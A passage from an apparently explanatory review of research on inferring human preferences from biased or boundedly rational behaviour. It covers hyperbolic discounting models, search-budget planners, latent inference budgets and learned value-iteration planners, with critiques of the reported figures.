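From Alice's walk, the observer infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the donut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could have resisted the donut. To see how much more, suppose the donut's payoffs and the café's immediate −10 stay fixed while the café's delayed payoff varies. If k = 1, Alice sets out for the café only if its delayed payoff is above 15.4, and she gives in at the donut shop's door only if it is below 37.5. The range is 16.3 to 72.9 if k = 2, and 11.6 to 12.0 if k = 0.1. The walk therefore limits which combinations of preferences and discount rate Alice could have, but doesn't determine either one. A weak discounter would need an improbably exact set of preferences to behave as she does, while a strong discounter could have almost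 any preference for the café above a certain minimum.

An observer who leaves out time inconsistency has trouble explaining the same walk. With the original payoffs and β = 1, a person who values the café at 10 and the donut at 0 goes into the donut shop about once in 22,000 times. The observer can keep the assumption that Alice prefers the café by lowering β to 0.1, which raises the probability to 27%, but a person that erratic could do almost anything next. Or the observer can conclude that Alice prefers donuts and passed the nearer branch by mistake, which gets her preferences backwards if she regrets choosing the donut.

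Beth's route has more possible explanations. She may be a sophisticated agent who wanted to avoid temptation. In that case, the café's value to her must fall within a range that depends on her discount rate, because if she cared enough about the café she could have walked safely past the donuts, and if she cared too little she would have gone straight to them. If the longer route also passes a closed noodle shop, she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The posterior therefore links her belief about the shop to her liking for noodles. If she was confident that it was open, she probably likes noodles, and if she wasn't, we can't infer from her route how much she likes them.

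In another example, the same person makes three trips, eating twice at the donut chain and once at the café. A Boltzmann model fitted to the destinations alone would imply that the donut had the higher utility, by (ln 2)/β. The model of Evans and colleagues instead gave a probability of 0.59 (95% interval ±0.05) that the person preferred the café. It could favor the café because the single trip there followed Beth's route, which makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. But 0.59 is only slightly above 0.5, and it depends on the prior. The figure rose when Evans and colleagues gave high noise a lower prior probability, and it should fall if high noise is considered more likely.

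### What human judges made of the walks

Alice is fictional, shown only as a line in a drawing, so she has no real preferences to check these answers against. Evans and colleagues instead asked people to interpret the drawings and compared their interpretations with the model's.

In their first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's walk. They knew that the walker was familiar with the neighbourhood, and they had already seen two trips that suggested she liked the café. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. The best-rated explanation was that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. Wanting variety, wanting a long walk and preferring donuts were rated lower. The explanations came from a pilot study in which people wrote their own, so the researchers did not introduce the idea of temptation. However, because the earlier trips showed what the walker liked,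 the experiment tested only whether people recognise a bias when they know the preference, which is easier than working out both.

In the second experiment, people saw a single walk, with no earlier trips and no information about what the walker knew, and wrote down why the walker had taken that route. There were 31 judges for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. Evans and colleagues sorted the explanations into four categories, each corresponding to a setting in the model, and few explanations fell outside them. For each walk, the model and the judges had the same three leading explanations. Neither ranked temptation first, although the researchers had designed the walks to illustrate it. The judges favoured false beliefs and plain preferences, suggesting that Alice hadn't known about the nearer branch or liked the second one better. The model's ranking was similar because time inconsistency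 explains these walks only for a narrow range of payoffs.

The third experiment comes closest to a test of joint inference. Fifty people saw the three trips and said which restaurant the walker preferred, and 27 of them (54%) chose the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the model's 0.59 and give a 95% interval of 7 points either way, which includes 50%. The interval should be about 14 points either way, because 7 points is only about one standard error for a sample of 50.

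The two figures also measure different things, since 59% is the probability that the café is the favourite and 54% is the share of judges who chose it. If every judge had thought the café 59% likely to be the favourite and had named the likelier option, all 50 would have chosen it. A split of 54 to 46 matches the model only if people choose each answer with the probability they assign to it. Still, many judges evidently did more than count meals. If they had answered in proportion to the meals they saw, only a third would have chosen the café.

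Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a project summary for its funder, the Future of Life Institute, reports that the team treated human judgements as a "gold standard", at least for simple everyday situations. This makes some sense, because the observer has to get normative assumptions from somewhere other than behaviour. Agreement with the judges is evidence that the model contains assumptions many people share, but it can't show that those assumptions are true. The labels on the buildings also gave the judges information, since everyone knows that people regret donuts more often than vegetables. Swapping the labels on the two restaurants would have shown how much of the agreement depended on the route.

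A better check is to ask the person who acted. People can be wrong about what they want, but they can report regretting a choice, such as eating the donut. According to Kumar, the project originally planned to use real-world data and compare the algorithm's inferences with people's own judgements of their preferences. The 2016 experiments didn't do this, and Evans and colleagues named alternatives to human judges as one of two priorities for further work.

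### Promises, mountains and habits

In the workshop paper *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015), Evans and colleagues applied the same method to procrastination and three kinds of limited planning. In their procrastination example, you can promise a friend comments on a paper that will be submitted in eight days. Reading it takes one tedious day and lowers your utility by 1. After that, you receive a reward R for each remaining day, because early comments are more useful. Each day between promising the comments and delivering them lowers your utility by a tiny amount.

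Suppose R is 0.6. An agent that promises now and does the work tomorrow collects R on six days, 3.6 in total, and loses 1 by doing the work. A naive agent with k = 1 values this plan at −1/2 + 0.6(1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/8) = 0.23, so it makes the promise. The next day, doing the work immediately is worth −0.04, while doing it tomorrow is worth 0.16, so the agent puts it off. It does the same every day until too little time remains for the work to be worthwhile, and the friend never receives the comments.

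An observer who assumes optimal planning can't make sense of the broken promise. An optimal agent would do the work if R were above about 0.17 and would never have made the promise if R were lower, so the observer concludes that R is low and that the person is very erratic. Evans and colleagues compared this observer with one who allowed for naive discounting. The second observer's estimate of R was higher, because a steep discount rate could also explain the broken promise. The estimate was still low because the observer had to give some weight to the possibility that the person might not care much about the friend.

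Their second example concerns people who ignore small risks. John chooses to climb a tall, spectacular peak with a small chance of disaster over a short, safe one. Evans and colleagues model him as imagining the outcome N times and averaging the results, rather than calculating the risk exactly. If the chance of disaster is 1% and he imagines ten climbs, there is a 90% chance that none of them ends badly and he plans as though the mountain were safe. An observer who assumes exact calculation has to conclude that John values the view enough to outweigh the danger. If the risk is 10% and disaster is 1,000 units worse than the safe climb, his choice implies that the view is worth at least 111 units more than the safe climb. If disaster is a million units worse, the same choice implies a value above 111,000. Kumar notes in a summary that the errors of a model assuming optimal planning can become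 arbitrarily large in such scenarios.

The remaining examples concern myopia. They include the short-sighted planner and an agent that counts later rewards but ignores the value of information it would gain after a certain time. For instance, someone new to a town might eat at restaurant A every evening without considering that one visit to restaurant B could improve a year of dinners. If we assume this person plans fully, we have to infer that A is so good that nothing else is worth trying, whereas allowing for myopia means A only has to be slightly better than the newcomer expects B to be.

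In each example, the observer's model included optimal planning as a possibility, so the behaviour could in principle count against the bias. But the researchers wrote the biases themselves and chose scenarios where they would matter. The results therefore show how much a missing bias can distort an inferred reward, but not how often people behave like John or whether an observer could tell these biases apart in someone who had several.

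### Failed plans

Boltzmann rationality implies a strange picture of error. The person knows the value of every action, however hard it is to calculate, and then sometimes takes the wrong one. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, placed the error in the planning instead. Their agent plans as follows:

1. It draws a random budget, which limits how many states it can examine.
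2. It searches for a route to its goal with a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm that examines states in order of the cost of reaching them plus the estimated distance left to the goal.
3. When the budget runs out, it adopts the partial plan that leads to the last state it selected.
4. It follows that plan without further thought until the plan ends or something unexpected happens, and then searches again.

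An agent that plans short-sightedly can fail completely. In one game, an agent has to collect single-use keys to open the doors between it and one of three coloured gems. It uses its first key to get closer to the blue gem and doesn't notice that it needed to collect two other keys first. An observer who knows that plans can be short-sighted will still infer that the agent wanted the blue gem.

To infer the goal, Tan and colleagues keep a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. They extend a plan only when the observed behaviour has reached its end, and they give more weight to hypotheses that match what the agent does. They compared this method with two Boltzmann models. Calculating Boltzmann behaviour requires the value of a very large number of states, and one of the models estimated these by sampling states at random. The other had the unrealistic advantage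 of seeing all the routes in advance, so that it could concentrate on the states that mattered. The table gives the percentage of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the agent's actions:

| Task | Possible goals | Search-budget model | Boltzmann, random sampling | Boltzmann, routes known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 67 | 92 | 86 |
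| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74 | 33 | 80 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91 | 56 | 96 |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87 | 5 | 100 |

The Boltzmann model with random sampling did no better than guessing on the gems and the servers. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this was largely because its calculations hadn't converged, so the result shows that Boltzmann models need a lot of computation, not that they are wrong about behaviour. When the calculation had help, the Boltzmann model did better than the search-budget model on all four tasks at this stage. The search-budget model did better earlier in the gem game, identifying 74% of goals after a quarter of the actions, against 44% for the Boltzmann model. A single detour for a key can reveal a lot about a plan, but a Boltzmann model may count it as another random step.

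The comparison also gave the search-budget model an advantage, because Tan and colleagues generated the non-optimal behaviour with the same planner and settings that the observer assumed. They then changed the demonstrators but not the observer. In the gem game, accuracy fell from 73% to 53% when the demonstrator gave up its searches much sooner, and to 58% when the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational. It rose to 80% for optimal demonstrators. When five people played, the observer identified their goals 79% of the time in the gem game and 73% in the block game. This is better evidence than agreement about a drawing, because there was a right answer to compare with. But with five players this was only a pilot study, and a player in a game with three gems has far fewer possible goals than a person in ordinary life.

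Tan and colleagues also had eight people watch ten routes, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and estimate the probability of each goal as the agent moved. Their average estimates correlated at 0.89 with those of the search-budget model and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann model with knowledge of the routes. The difference was clearest when an agent turned back. The judges quickly abandoned the goal it had been approaching, but the Boltzmann model continued to favour that goal because it assigns a fair probability to an agent undoing its own steps.

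Tan and colleagues' method accounts for limited planning but doesn't measure how limited the planner is. The observer infers a goal from a short list, along with the partial plans that would explain each action. The researchers hand-picked the typical search budget, the noise in the search and the method of estimating distances, whereas Evans and colleagues inferred the discount rate from the data. Fixing these settings in advance made the method fast enough to handle a task with about 10^30 states.

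### Estimating how far people think ahead

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treated the agent's inference budget as an unknown. In their opening example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when the route is simple. When the route to the orange star is harder to find but not longer, the agent goes to the blue star. A planner with limited search can explain this change, but no Boltzmann model with fixed rewards can, because the value of reaching each star is the same as before.

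In their model, each group of people has its own probability distribution over budgets n, and the probability of an action is an average over those budgets:

P(a|s) = Σ P(n) π(a|s; r, n)

Here π(a|s; r, n) is the probability of action a for someone who has reward function r and stops planning after n rounds. Normally the researcher would need a separate calculation for every possible n. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using planners that improve their answer step by step. A search that looks 20 moves ahead produces the answers for 1 to 19 moves on the way, so one run evaluates all 20 budgets. The researcher then adjusts the rewards and the budget distributions together to make the observed actions as probable as possible.

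Jacob and colleagues first tried this on simulated agents in mazes with five exits of different value. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead, and the method was given the form of their planner, including the rule of thumb they used to judge a position. It inferred how far ahead the agents looked almost perfectly. It correctly predicted 44% of their next moves, against 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that assumed every agent looked 20 moves ahead. Jacob and colleagues suggest that all the remaining errors came from the inferred values of the exits, though some may have been unavoidable because the agents chose their moves partly at random. If this explanation is right, the method learned the bias better than the reward, even though its model of the planner was correct.

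The other two tests used people. One was a colour game in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. Planning here means thinking about how the listener will interpret a word. For example, a speaker who would normally call a patch purple may call it blue if another patch is also purple. The data covered 46,994 rounds in 948 games. When Jacob and colleagues grouped the players by skill, the budget model identified the speaker's intended colour 84.0% of the time, the Boltzmann model 83.9%, and a model in which speakers ignored the listener 83.3%. When they grouped the rounds by difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse than the Boltzmann model, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

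We can't tell from differences this small which model of the speakers is right. The inferred budgets are more informative. Speakers appeared to think about the listener only in the hardest rounds. The least successful players appeared never to do so, while stronger players appeared to do so some of the time. The Boltzmann model's noise parameter showed no such clear pattern. The researchers had sorted the players by success rate, but that didn't force the model to assign bigger budgets to the more successful groups.

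For chess, they used a planner that builds a tree of possible continuations, with the budget setting the size of the tree. They trained a neural network on about 6 million human moves to suggest moves and evaluate positions. They then fitted the budgets to about 75,000 moves with known player ratings and time limits. The budget model predicted 44.2% of moves. A rival model that varied how closely players stuck to their first instincts predicted between 43.6% and 43.8%, and the network alone predicted 42.1%. Inferred budgets increased with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The increase with time allowed is independent evidence that the inferred budget is related to thinking, because players have more time to think in slower games.

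In the chess study, Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wants to win, rather than estimating the reward together with the budget. They trained the network's evaluations first and kept them fixed while they fitted the budgets. The assumption is reasonable for rated chess, where people mostly want to win. But a strong player who deliberately makes weak moves to give a child a chance would appear in this model as someone who hardly thinks ahead.

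## Learning the whole planner from simulated demonstrators

In the bias models described so far, researchers chose a bias, such as hyperbolic discounting or limited search, wrote down its formula, and usually learned only its strength from data. Shah and colleagues instead trained a neural network to reproduce a demonstrator's planning, faults included, and then worked backwards through the trained network from behaviour to reward. They thought that anyone with a complete list of human biases should use it, but nobody has one, and people may go wrong in ways that no researcher has thought to model.

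### A neural network that plans

For this to work, the network has to take a reward function as input, and its output has to change sensibly when the reward changes. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network (VIN), an architecture that Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) had introduced.

Value iteration is a standard way to calculate an optimal policy. It gives every square a value of zero and then repeats two steps:

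Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) over all actions a

Here γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over the squares s′ where the agent might land. For example, a corridor might have four squares, A to D, with a prize of 10 on D, where the game ends. Moves never fail and γ is 0.9. After one round, D is worth 10 and the other squares are worth 0. After two rounds C is worth 9, after three B is worth 8.1, and after four A is worth 7.29. The prize affects one more square in each round. After enough rounds, the agent only has to step towards the neighbour with the highest value.

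Tamar and colleagues noticed that image-recognition networks already perform both steps. A convolution slides a small table of weights across a picture and replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. If the picture is a map of values and the weights are discounted transition probabilities, this sum is the second term of Q. Suppose "move right" works 80% of the time, slips up 10% of the time and slips down 10% of the time. The table for that action then has 0.72 on the right-hand neighbour and 0.09 on the squares above and below. The network has one table for each action and keeps the largest result at each square. A VIN repeats this for a fixed number of rounds and learns the weights from data.

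The network learns the weights, so they don't have to match the real world. A demonstrator who thinks that "move right" works 97% of the time plans as though the right-hand weight were 0.87, and a network trained on this demonstrator's moves could learn the same weight. Other biases are harder to represent exactly. For example, the network can only approximate hyperbolic discounting, because its weights are the same in every round and so it most naturally takes off a fixed percentage for each step. Shah told Daniel Filan in a 2020 interview for the podcast AXRP that he thought the networks could get very close to all the biases in the study.

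The planning structure helps a network find routes on new maps. Tamar and colleagues trained VINs on optimal routes and tested them on unfamiliar 28×28 grids with obstacles. The VINs reached the goal 97% of the time, while two networks without the planning structure did so 74% and 77% of the time.

Shah and colleagues gave their VIN ten rounds for grids 14 squares wide. Even without walls, the corners of such a grid are 12 to 14 moves from the centre, so a prize in a corner might not affect the network's plan. Tamar and colleagues had used 20 rounds for their 16×16 grids in one set of experiments. Shah told Filan that the horizon was probably too short for exactly optimal planning. He also recalled that the network learned badly until he worked out by hand which weights optimal planning would need, found that his architecture couldn't represent them, and added a layer.

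### From behaviour back to reward

Write θ for the network's weights and f(a|s; w, r, θ) for the probability it gives to action a on square s, given world model w and reward function r. Shah and colleagues measure the mismatch with the demonstrator's policy π by the cross-entropy:

L = −Σ π(a|s) log f(a|s; w, r, θ)

The sum runs over all squares and actions. If the demonstrator always goes right on a square and the network gives that move a probability of 0.2, the square adds 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.8, it adds 0.22.

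A computer can calculate how L would change if any number that enters the network changed slightly. To train the planner, Shah and colleagues hold the rewards fixed and adjust the weights in whatever direction reduces L. To infer a reward, they freeze the weights and adjust the rewards on the squares until the planner does what the demonstrator did. They compare this to a technique for studying image classifiers, in which researchers keep the network fixed and alter the picture. If the planner has learned the right bias, the inferred reward should be free of it.

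The code implements the assumption that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks only by using one network for all the grids, with a mild penalty on large weights. Shah told Filan that he couldn't formally define "the same way", because a planner with a separate rule for every grid is technically still a single planner. He relied instead on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. But Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that simplicity can't rule out a planner that minimizes the negative of the true reward. Shah and colleagues therefore built two algorithms, one that uses known rewards and one based on the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

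The known-reward algorithm trains the planner on 7,000 grids, using the demonstrator's policy and the true reward for each. It then freezes the planner and infers the rewards of 1,000 more grids from the demonstrator's policies alone.

The algorithm that assumes near-optimality sees 8,000 of the demonstrator's policies and none of the rewards:

1. It generates 7,000 random grids with rewards and calculates the optimal policy for each.
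2. It trains the network to imitate those policies, which gives a roughly optimal planner.
3. It infers a first guess at the demonstrator's rewards through that planner.
4. It adjusts the weights and the rewards together until they reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour.

Step 4 does not penalise the planner for moving away from optimality. The algorithm relies on gradient descent to keep the planner close to optimal, because gradient descent moves in small steps and tends to stop at a solution near its starting point. Filan objected that the strength of the near-optimality assumption then depends on incidental settings, such as the step size and the length of training. Shah agreed that an explicit penalty for leaving the optimal weights would be easier to control, and said that starting from an optimal planner was the first approach that occurred to him.

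### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on random 14×14 grids. Each grid had seven squares with a positive or negative reward, all reachable from the start, and walls filled no more than half of it. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) later reran the test in *Supervised Reward Inference* and gave more of its settings. The agent starts in the centre, the transition noise is 0.2, and each move carries a penalty of 0.01.

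The demonstrators were six planners, made by altering value iteration. One was optimal. Two discounted hyperbolically, one naively and one with foresight. Another was short-sighted. The overconfident planner overestimated the probability of each move's most likely result, and the underconfident planner underestimated it. Each planner had a version that always took the action it rated best and a version that added Boltzmann noise with β = 1, making twelve demonstrators in all. Shah and colleagues ran every method on each demonstrator with ten different random seeds.

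They also tested fixing the planner in advance, as ordinary IRL does. To keep the comparison fair, they still used a VIN, but trained it on simulated optimal or Boltzmann-rational agents rather than on the demonstrator.

They scored an inferred reward by giving it to an optimal planner and measuring how much true reward the resulting behaviour collected, as a percentage of the maximum. The last two columns below split their averages by whether the demonstrator was noisy:

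| Method | All twelve | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner assumed optimal | 67.0 | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Planner assumed Boltzmann | 79.7 | 74.6 | 84.8 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.6 | 92.5 |
| Joint training from an optimal start | 86.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Joint training without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

On average, both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions, as Shah and colleagues had predicted. But most of the advantage over assuming optimality comes from the noisy demonstrators. For the other six, learning the planner from 7,000 known rewards did no better on average than assuming the demonstrator was optimal, even though five of the six weren't.

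The scoring method helps explain this. Shah told Filan that success mostly depended on finding the square with the highest reward. A biased demonstrator who eventually gets to that square and stays there reveals where it is, and an optimal planner can then collect most of the available reward. So a score of 87% doesn't mean the inferred rewards were 87% right. If the best square is worth 10 and another is worth 6, inferred rewards of 10 and 0 could score almost as well as the true ones, but they would be a poor guide if the best square later became unreachable.

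Noise is harder to handle with the wrong model. A VIN trained on optimal agents scored from 7.0% (overconfident) to 86.7% (underconfident) on noisy demonstrators. A planner that nearly always picks the best action can reproduce evenly spread choices only if all the options have about the same value, so the fit probably flattened the rewards. Joint training started with this same planner and raised the average score on noisy demonstrators from 47.4% to 85.8%. It used no true rewards, so the planner must have learned from behaviour alone that the demonstrators made random errors.

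To see whether the network also learned the systematic biases, we can compare the learning algorithms with the Boltzmann assumption on noisy demonstrators, since that assumption already allows for noise:

| Demonstrator, with noise | Assumed Boltzmann | Known rewards | Joint, optimal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Naive hyperbolic | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |
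| Short-sighted | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 |
| Overconfident | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Underconfident | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |

With known rewards, the network gained more than 20 percentage points on both hyperbolic discounters and about 5 on the short-sighted planner, but lost about 5 on the overconfident one. Without known rewards, joint training did about as well as the Boltzmann assumption in every case. A version that alternated between adjusting the planner and the rewards did somewhat better on the hyperbolic discounters, at 82.5% and 80.1%, but fell far short of the network trained on known rewards.

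These two demonstrators also account for all of the known-reward algorithm's lead. On the other ten, it averages 87.7% and joint training averages 88.4%. Shah had expected known rewards to help much more. He and his colleagues suggest that joint training benefited from the 7,000 simulated optimal policies, which the known-reward algorithm never saw, and that the assumption that demonstrators are near-optimal was true for most of them.

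### Good predictions with a useless reward

Joint training without the optimal start collected 2.6% of the available reward, as we would expect from theory. Positive and negative rewards were about equally common, so planning for a random reward function would earn about zero on average.

The surprising figures are in an appendix, where Shah and colleagues report how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions. They kept the rewards the same but moved the walls, so a method couldn't succeed by memorising routes. The results for the optimal demonstrator without noise are:

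| Method | Reward obtained (%) | Actions predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1 | 25.7 |
| Joint training, optimal start | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| VIN assumed optimal | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| VIN assumed Boltzmann | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Joint training, no optimal start | 2.6 | 72.4 |

The method that predicted actions best recovered almost nothing of value, and the method that inferred the best reward predicted little better than a guess among the five actions. Shah and colleagues note that several actions are often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult for every method, but that doesn't explain why the methods rank so differently on prediction and reward. Joint training without the optimal start was the best predictor for all twelve demonstrators, so the optimal demonstrator is not a special case. (The exact planner is a version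 of value iteration with no learned weights.)

This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in a trained network. Training without an anchor only requires the planner and the reward to produce the right actions together, so a high number need not mean that the demonstrator likes a square. The network could mark the demonstrator's favourite squares with negative numbers and learn to head for those, or use a more complicated code. It would still predict correctly when the walls moved, because its planner was learned together with that code. The failure appears when someone gives the numbers to an optimal planner, which treats higher numbers as better. Training the network first on optimal behaviour prevents this by fixing what the numbers mean before it is trained on the demonstrator.

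Joint training without the optimal start appears to have failed completely. Its published score was 2.6%, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, for each of the twelve demonstrators. Identical results would be very unlikely unless the optimal planner's behaviour, given the rewards from this training, had nothing to do with the demonstrator.

Tamar and colleagues had found a related gap between predicting single moves and completing a task. On their largest grids, one of the networks without planning structure had a lower prediction error than the VIN, 0.09 against 0.11, but reached the goal 20 percentage points less often. They concluded that the VIN made its mistakes where they mattered less. A network that predicts almost every move correctly can still fail to reach the goal if it makes a mistake at the only doorway on the route.

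Researchers who study people usually don't know their subjects' true rewards, so they compare models by how well the models predict new choices. On these grids, that test would have selected a method that learned almost nothing about the demonstrator's reward.

### The cost of an approximate planner

Shah and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Their evidence comes from a test on the optimal demonstrator, in which they replaced the VIN with value iteration, using a smooth approximation to the maximum so that they could still infer the reward from behaviour. The exact planner obtained 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the known-reward algorithm and 86.2% for the algorithm that starts from an optimal planner.

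The last figure, 86.2%, seems to be a mistake. In the appendix, it is the score for the version that alternates between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards. The algorithm as Shah and colleagues define it trains both together, and it scored 88.5%. The correction narrows the gap from about 12 points to about 10 but doesn't change the argument.

A bigger difficulty is that the exact planner had the right model of this demonstrator. The appendix also gives its results for the other eleven, where its model was wrong. Over all twelve, it averaged 71.9%, well below the learning algorithms' 89.5% and 86.4%, so learning an approximate planner worked better overall than using an exact planner whose model was usually wrong. The exact planner averaged 95.8% without noise but only 48.1% with it, and it fell to 8.7% on both the noisy unbiased and the noisy overconfident demonstrators.

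The exact planner and the VIN trained on optimal agents make roughly the same assumption about the demonstrator, so the difference between them is mostly the loss from approximation. This loss is 9 points without noise, less than 1 point with noise, and about 5 points overall. Learning the planner from known rewards, instead of assuming an optimal one, gained 22 points overall, so by this measure the benefit is larger than the loss.

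The claim in the abstract could still be right about the choice that most researchers face. Most would use an exact Boltzmann planner rather than a model with no noise, but the published tables don't include that planner. If it did as well on noisy demonstrators as the exact noiseless planner did on those without noise, it would beat the learned planners on most of the noisy ones. Shah told Filan that someone who assumed Boltzmann rationality would do better without a neural network as the planner. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't measure it. On the noisy hyperbolic discounters, the known-reward algorithm scored above 98%, so an exact Boltzmann planner could hardly have done better.

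### What simulated demonstrators leave out

Shah and colleagues call the lack of real people a core limitation of their study. Besides the need for true rewards, they point out that so much data would be hard to collect from people. Several features of the simulations probably made the problem easier than it would be with people.

The most important limitation is that the demonstrators match the network. Shah and colleagues made every biased demonstrator by altering value iteration, then fitted them with a network built to perform value iteration. People may plan by rules of thumb, by copying others or by habit, and a network with this structure might not be able to represent such methods at all. The result shows that a flexible planner can discover a departure from value iteration, but not whether it could discover how a person plans.

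Each demonstrator also had a single bias, of fixed strength, across all 8,000 tasks, which is unlikely to be true of any person. Pooling data from many people would supply more demonstrations, but their biases would differ, and a single network would tend to average them.

The algorithms also received far more information than an observer of real people, who sees a few paths through a few places. Each "demonstration" was a complete policy, giving the exact probability of every action on every open square. Each grid had at least 98 open squares, so 8,000 policies cover more than 780,000 situations, including ones the demonstrator would rarely or never reach. Shah and colleagues say their algorithms would be easy to adapt to paths, but tested them only on policies.

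Finally, the demonstrators saw the grid correctly. Overconfident planners misjudged how reliably their moves worked, but in the same way everywhere. Filan pointed out that many human biases consist of drawing wrong conclusions about a particular situation, as the person who walks to a closed café does. Shah replied that one could treat such a mistake as part of the planner, which would turn the true world into a false one and then plan in the false one. He conceded that his networks didn't do this, because they learned one distorted set of transition probabilities for all the grids.

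### Newer networks and later doubts

Shah and colleagues expected their algorithms to improve as planning networks did. Later papers describe some weaknesses of VINs. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that a VIN often gets stuck at a false peak in its map of values and stops moving. It attributes this partly to the design, which treats every action as available on every square, including walls. *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022) explains that a longer horizon needs more rounds, and that each added round takes more computation because ordinary training has to work back through all of them. Both papers are about navigation, and nobody appears to have used a newer planning network to repeat the attempt to learn a demonstrator's biases.

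Schwarzer and colleagues used the same grids but left out the planner and trained a network to infer rewards directly from a policy. The network, a type designed for images, takes in the demonstrator's action probabilities and the position of the walls, and outputs a reward for every square. They trained it on 5,000 grids with known rewards, used 2,000 more to check its progress and tested it on 1,000. Over 30 trials, it matched or beat the known-reward algorithm for all twelve demonstrators and came close to the maximum for each.

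They suggest that it did better because it avoided two sources of error, approximating the planner and then working backwards through the approximation. It may also have benefited from seeing thousands of true reward maps, from which it could learn that only seven squares in each grid have nonzero rewards. Shah and colleagues placed no restriction on the rewards they inferred. The newer network may also be better suited to the task, so the comparison doesn't establish that learning a planner is a bad idea.

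Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, their method converges on the average reward that a perfect Bayesian observer would infer. The proof requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training behaviour. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, which met this condition, some demonstrators reached for a point on the opposite side of the table from the true goal. The method handled this well because the network can learn to reverse a consistent mistake from enough examples labelled with the true goal. Random movements did more harm because they destroy information that training cannot restore.

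The method also worked when the demonstrator only gestured. In a task that required moving an object to a target, the demonstrator reached towards the target without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards moved the object 82% of the way to the target on average, against 90% for one trained on the true rewards. However, this required data from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their reward. In a version of the task with more misleading demonstrations, reducing the data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each cut the average distance covered to 2%.

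This is the best result on the grids for recovering rewards, but the trained network doesn't provide a model of human rationality. Nobody can read a discount rate or planning horizon from it, and it can't predict what the demonstrator would do next. If the next demonstrator has a different bias, the network will still output a reward map. A learned planner might fail to reproduce the new behaviour, and the researcher would then know that something was wrong.

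Shah began the project thinking that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function, so the task was to learn the right one from human behaviour. By 2020, when Filan interviewed him, he was fairly confident that learning a reward from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work, and he wasn't convinced that the paper would matter for advanced AI. He expected helpful systems to learn what people want mainly by other means, such as asking them, with observation of behaviour contributing much less than a fifth. He had also accepted much of the case for the Boltzmann model, though he still expected it to need more data than a correct bias model and to mistake systematic errors for preferences.

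Both the known-reward algorithm and the method of Schwarzer and colleagues need known rewards. Filan pointed out that with people, even money doesn't give a known reward, because a second $100 may be worth less to someone than the first. Economists sometimes pay in lottery tickets instead. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning that one does, so they should be worth exactly twice as much to anyone who maximises expected utility. This method fails for people who misjudge probabilities or weigh them unevenly, so a researcher who uses it has to assume that this kind of bias is absent in order to measure the others.

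## Estimating false beliefs and limited attention when the reward is known

Shah and colleagues needed thousands of tasks with known rewards to train a planner that had no separate parts for beliefs, attention or patience. A researcher can manage with far less data by fixing most of the planner and estimating only one part. The researcher gives someone a task with a known reward and assumes that the person plans almost optimally, given what they believe or notice. Any consistent departure from the best behaviour must then come from a false belief or from something the person overlooked. After estimating that belief or oversight, the researcher can use ordinary IRL to infer rewards in other tasks.

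Suppose a researcher pays a walker to reach a cabin, and the payment is worth 10 to the walker. The road always leads there but costs 4 in effort. A path through the woods costs nothing, but the walker may get lost. Let p be the walker's own estimate of the chance of getting through, and r whatever the walker feels about being in the woods. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1,

log [P(woods) / P(road)] = 10p + r − 6

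If the walker takes the woods 27% of the time, the left side is −1, so 10p + r = 5. The walker may be indifferent to the woods (r = 0) and give the path a 50% chance, or dislike the woods (r = −3) and give the path an 80% chance. A researcher who assumes that r is 0 can conclude that p is 0.5.

In spring, when the woods are full of bluebells, the walker makes the same trip for the same payment and takes the path 73% of the time. The left side is now +1. Suppose the path really works 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that the walker knows this calculates r = −1 and concludes that the walker dislikes the woods even in flower. Using the earlier estimate of the walker's belief, 0.5, instead gives r = 2, which means that the walker likes them. Correcting for the false belief this way is right only if the walker had no feelings about the woods in the first task and still held the same belief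 in spring.

### A lander that falls faster than expected

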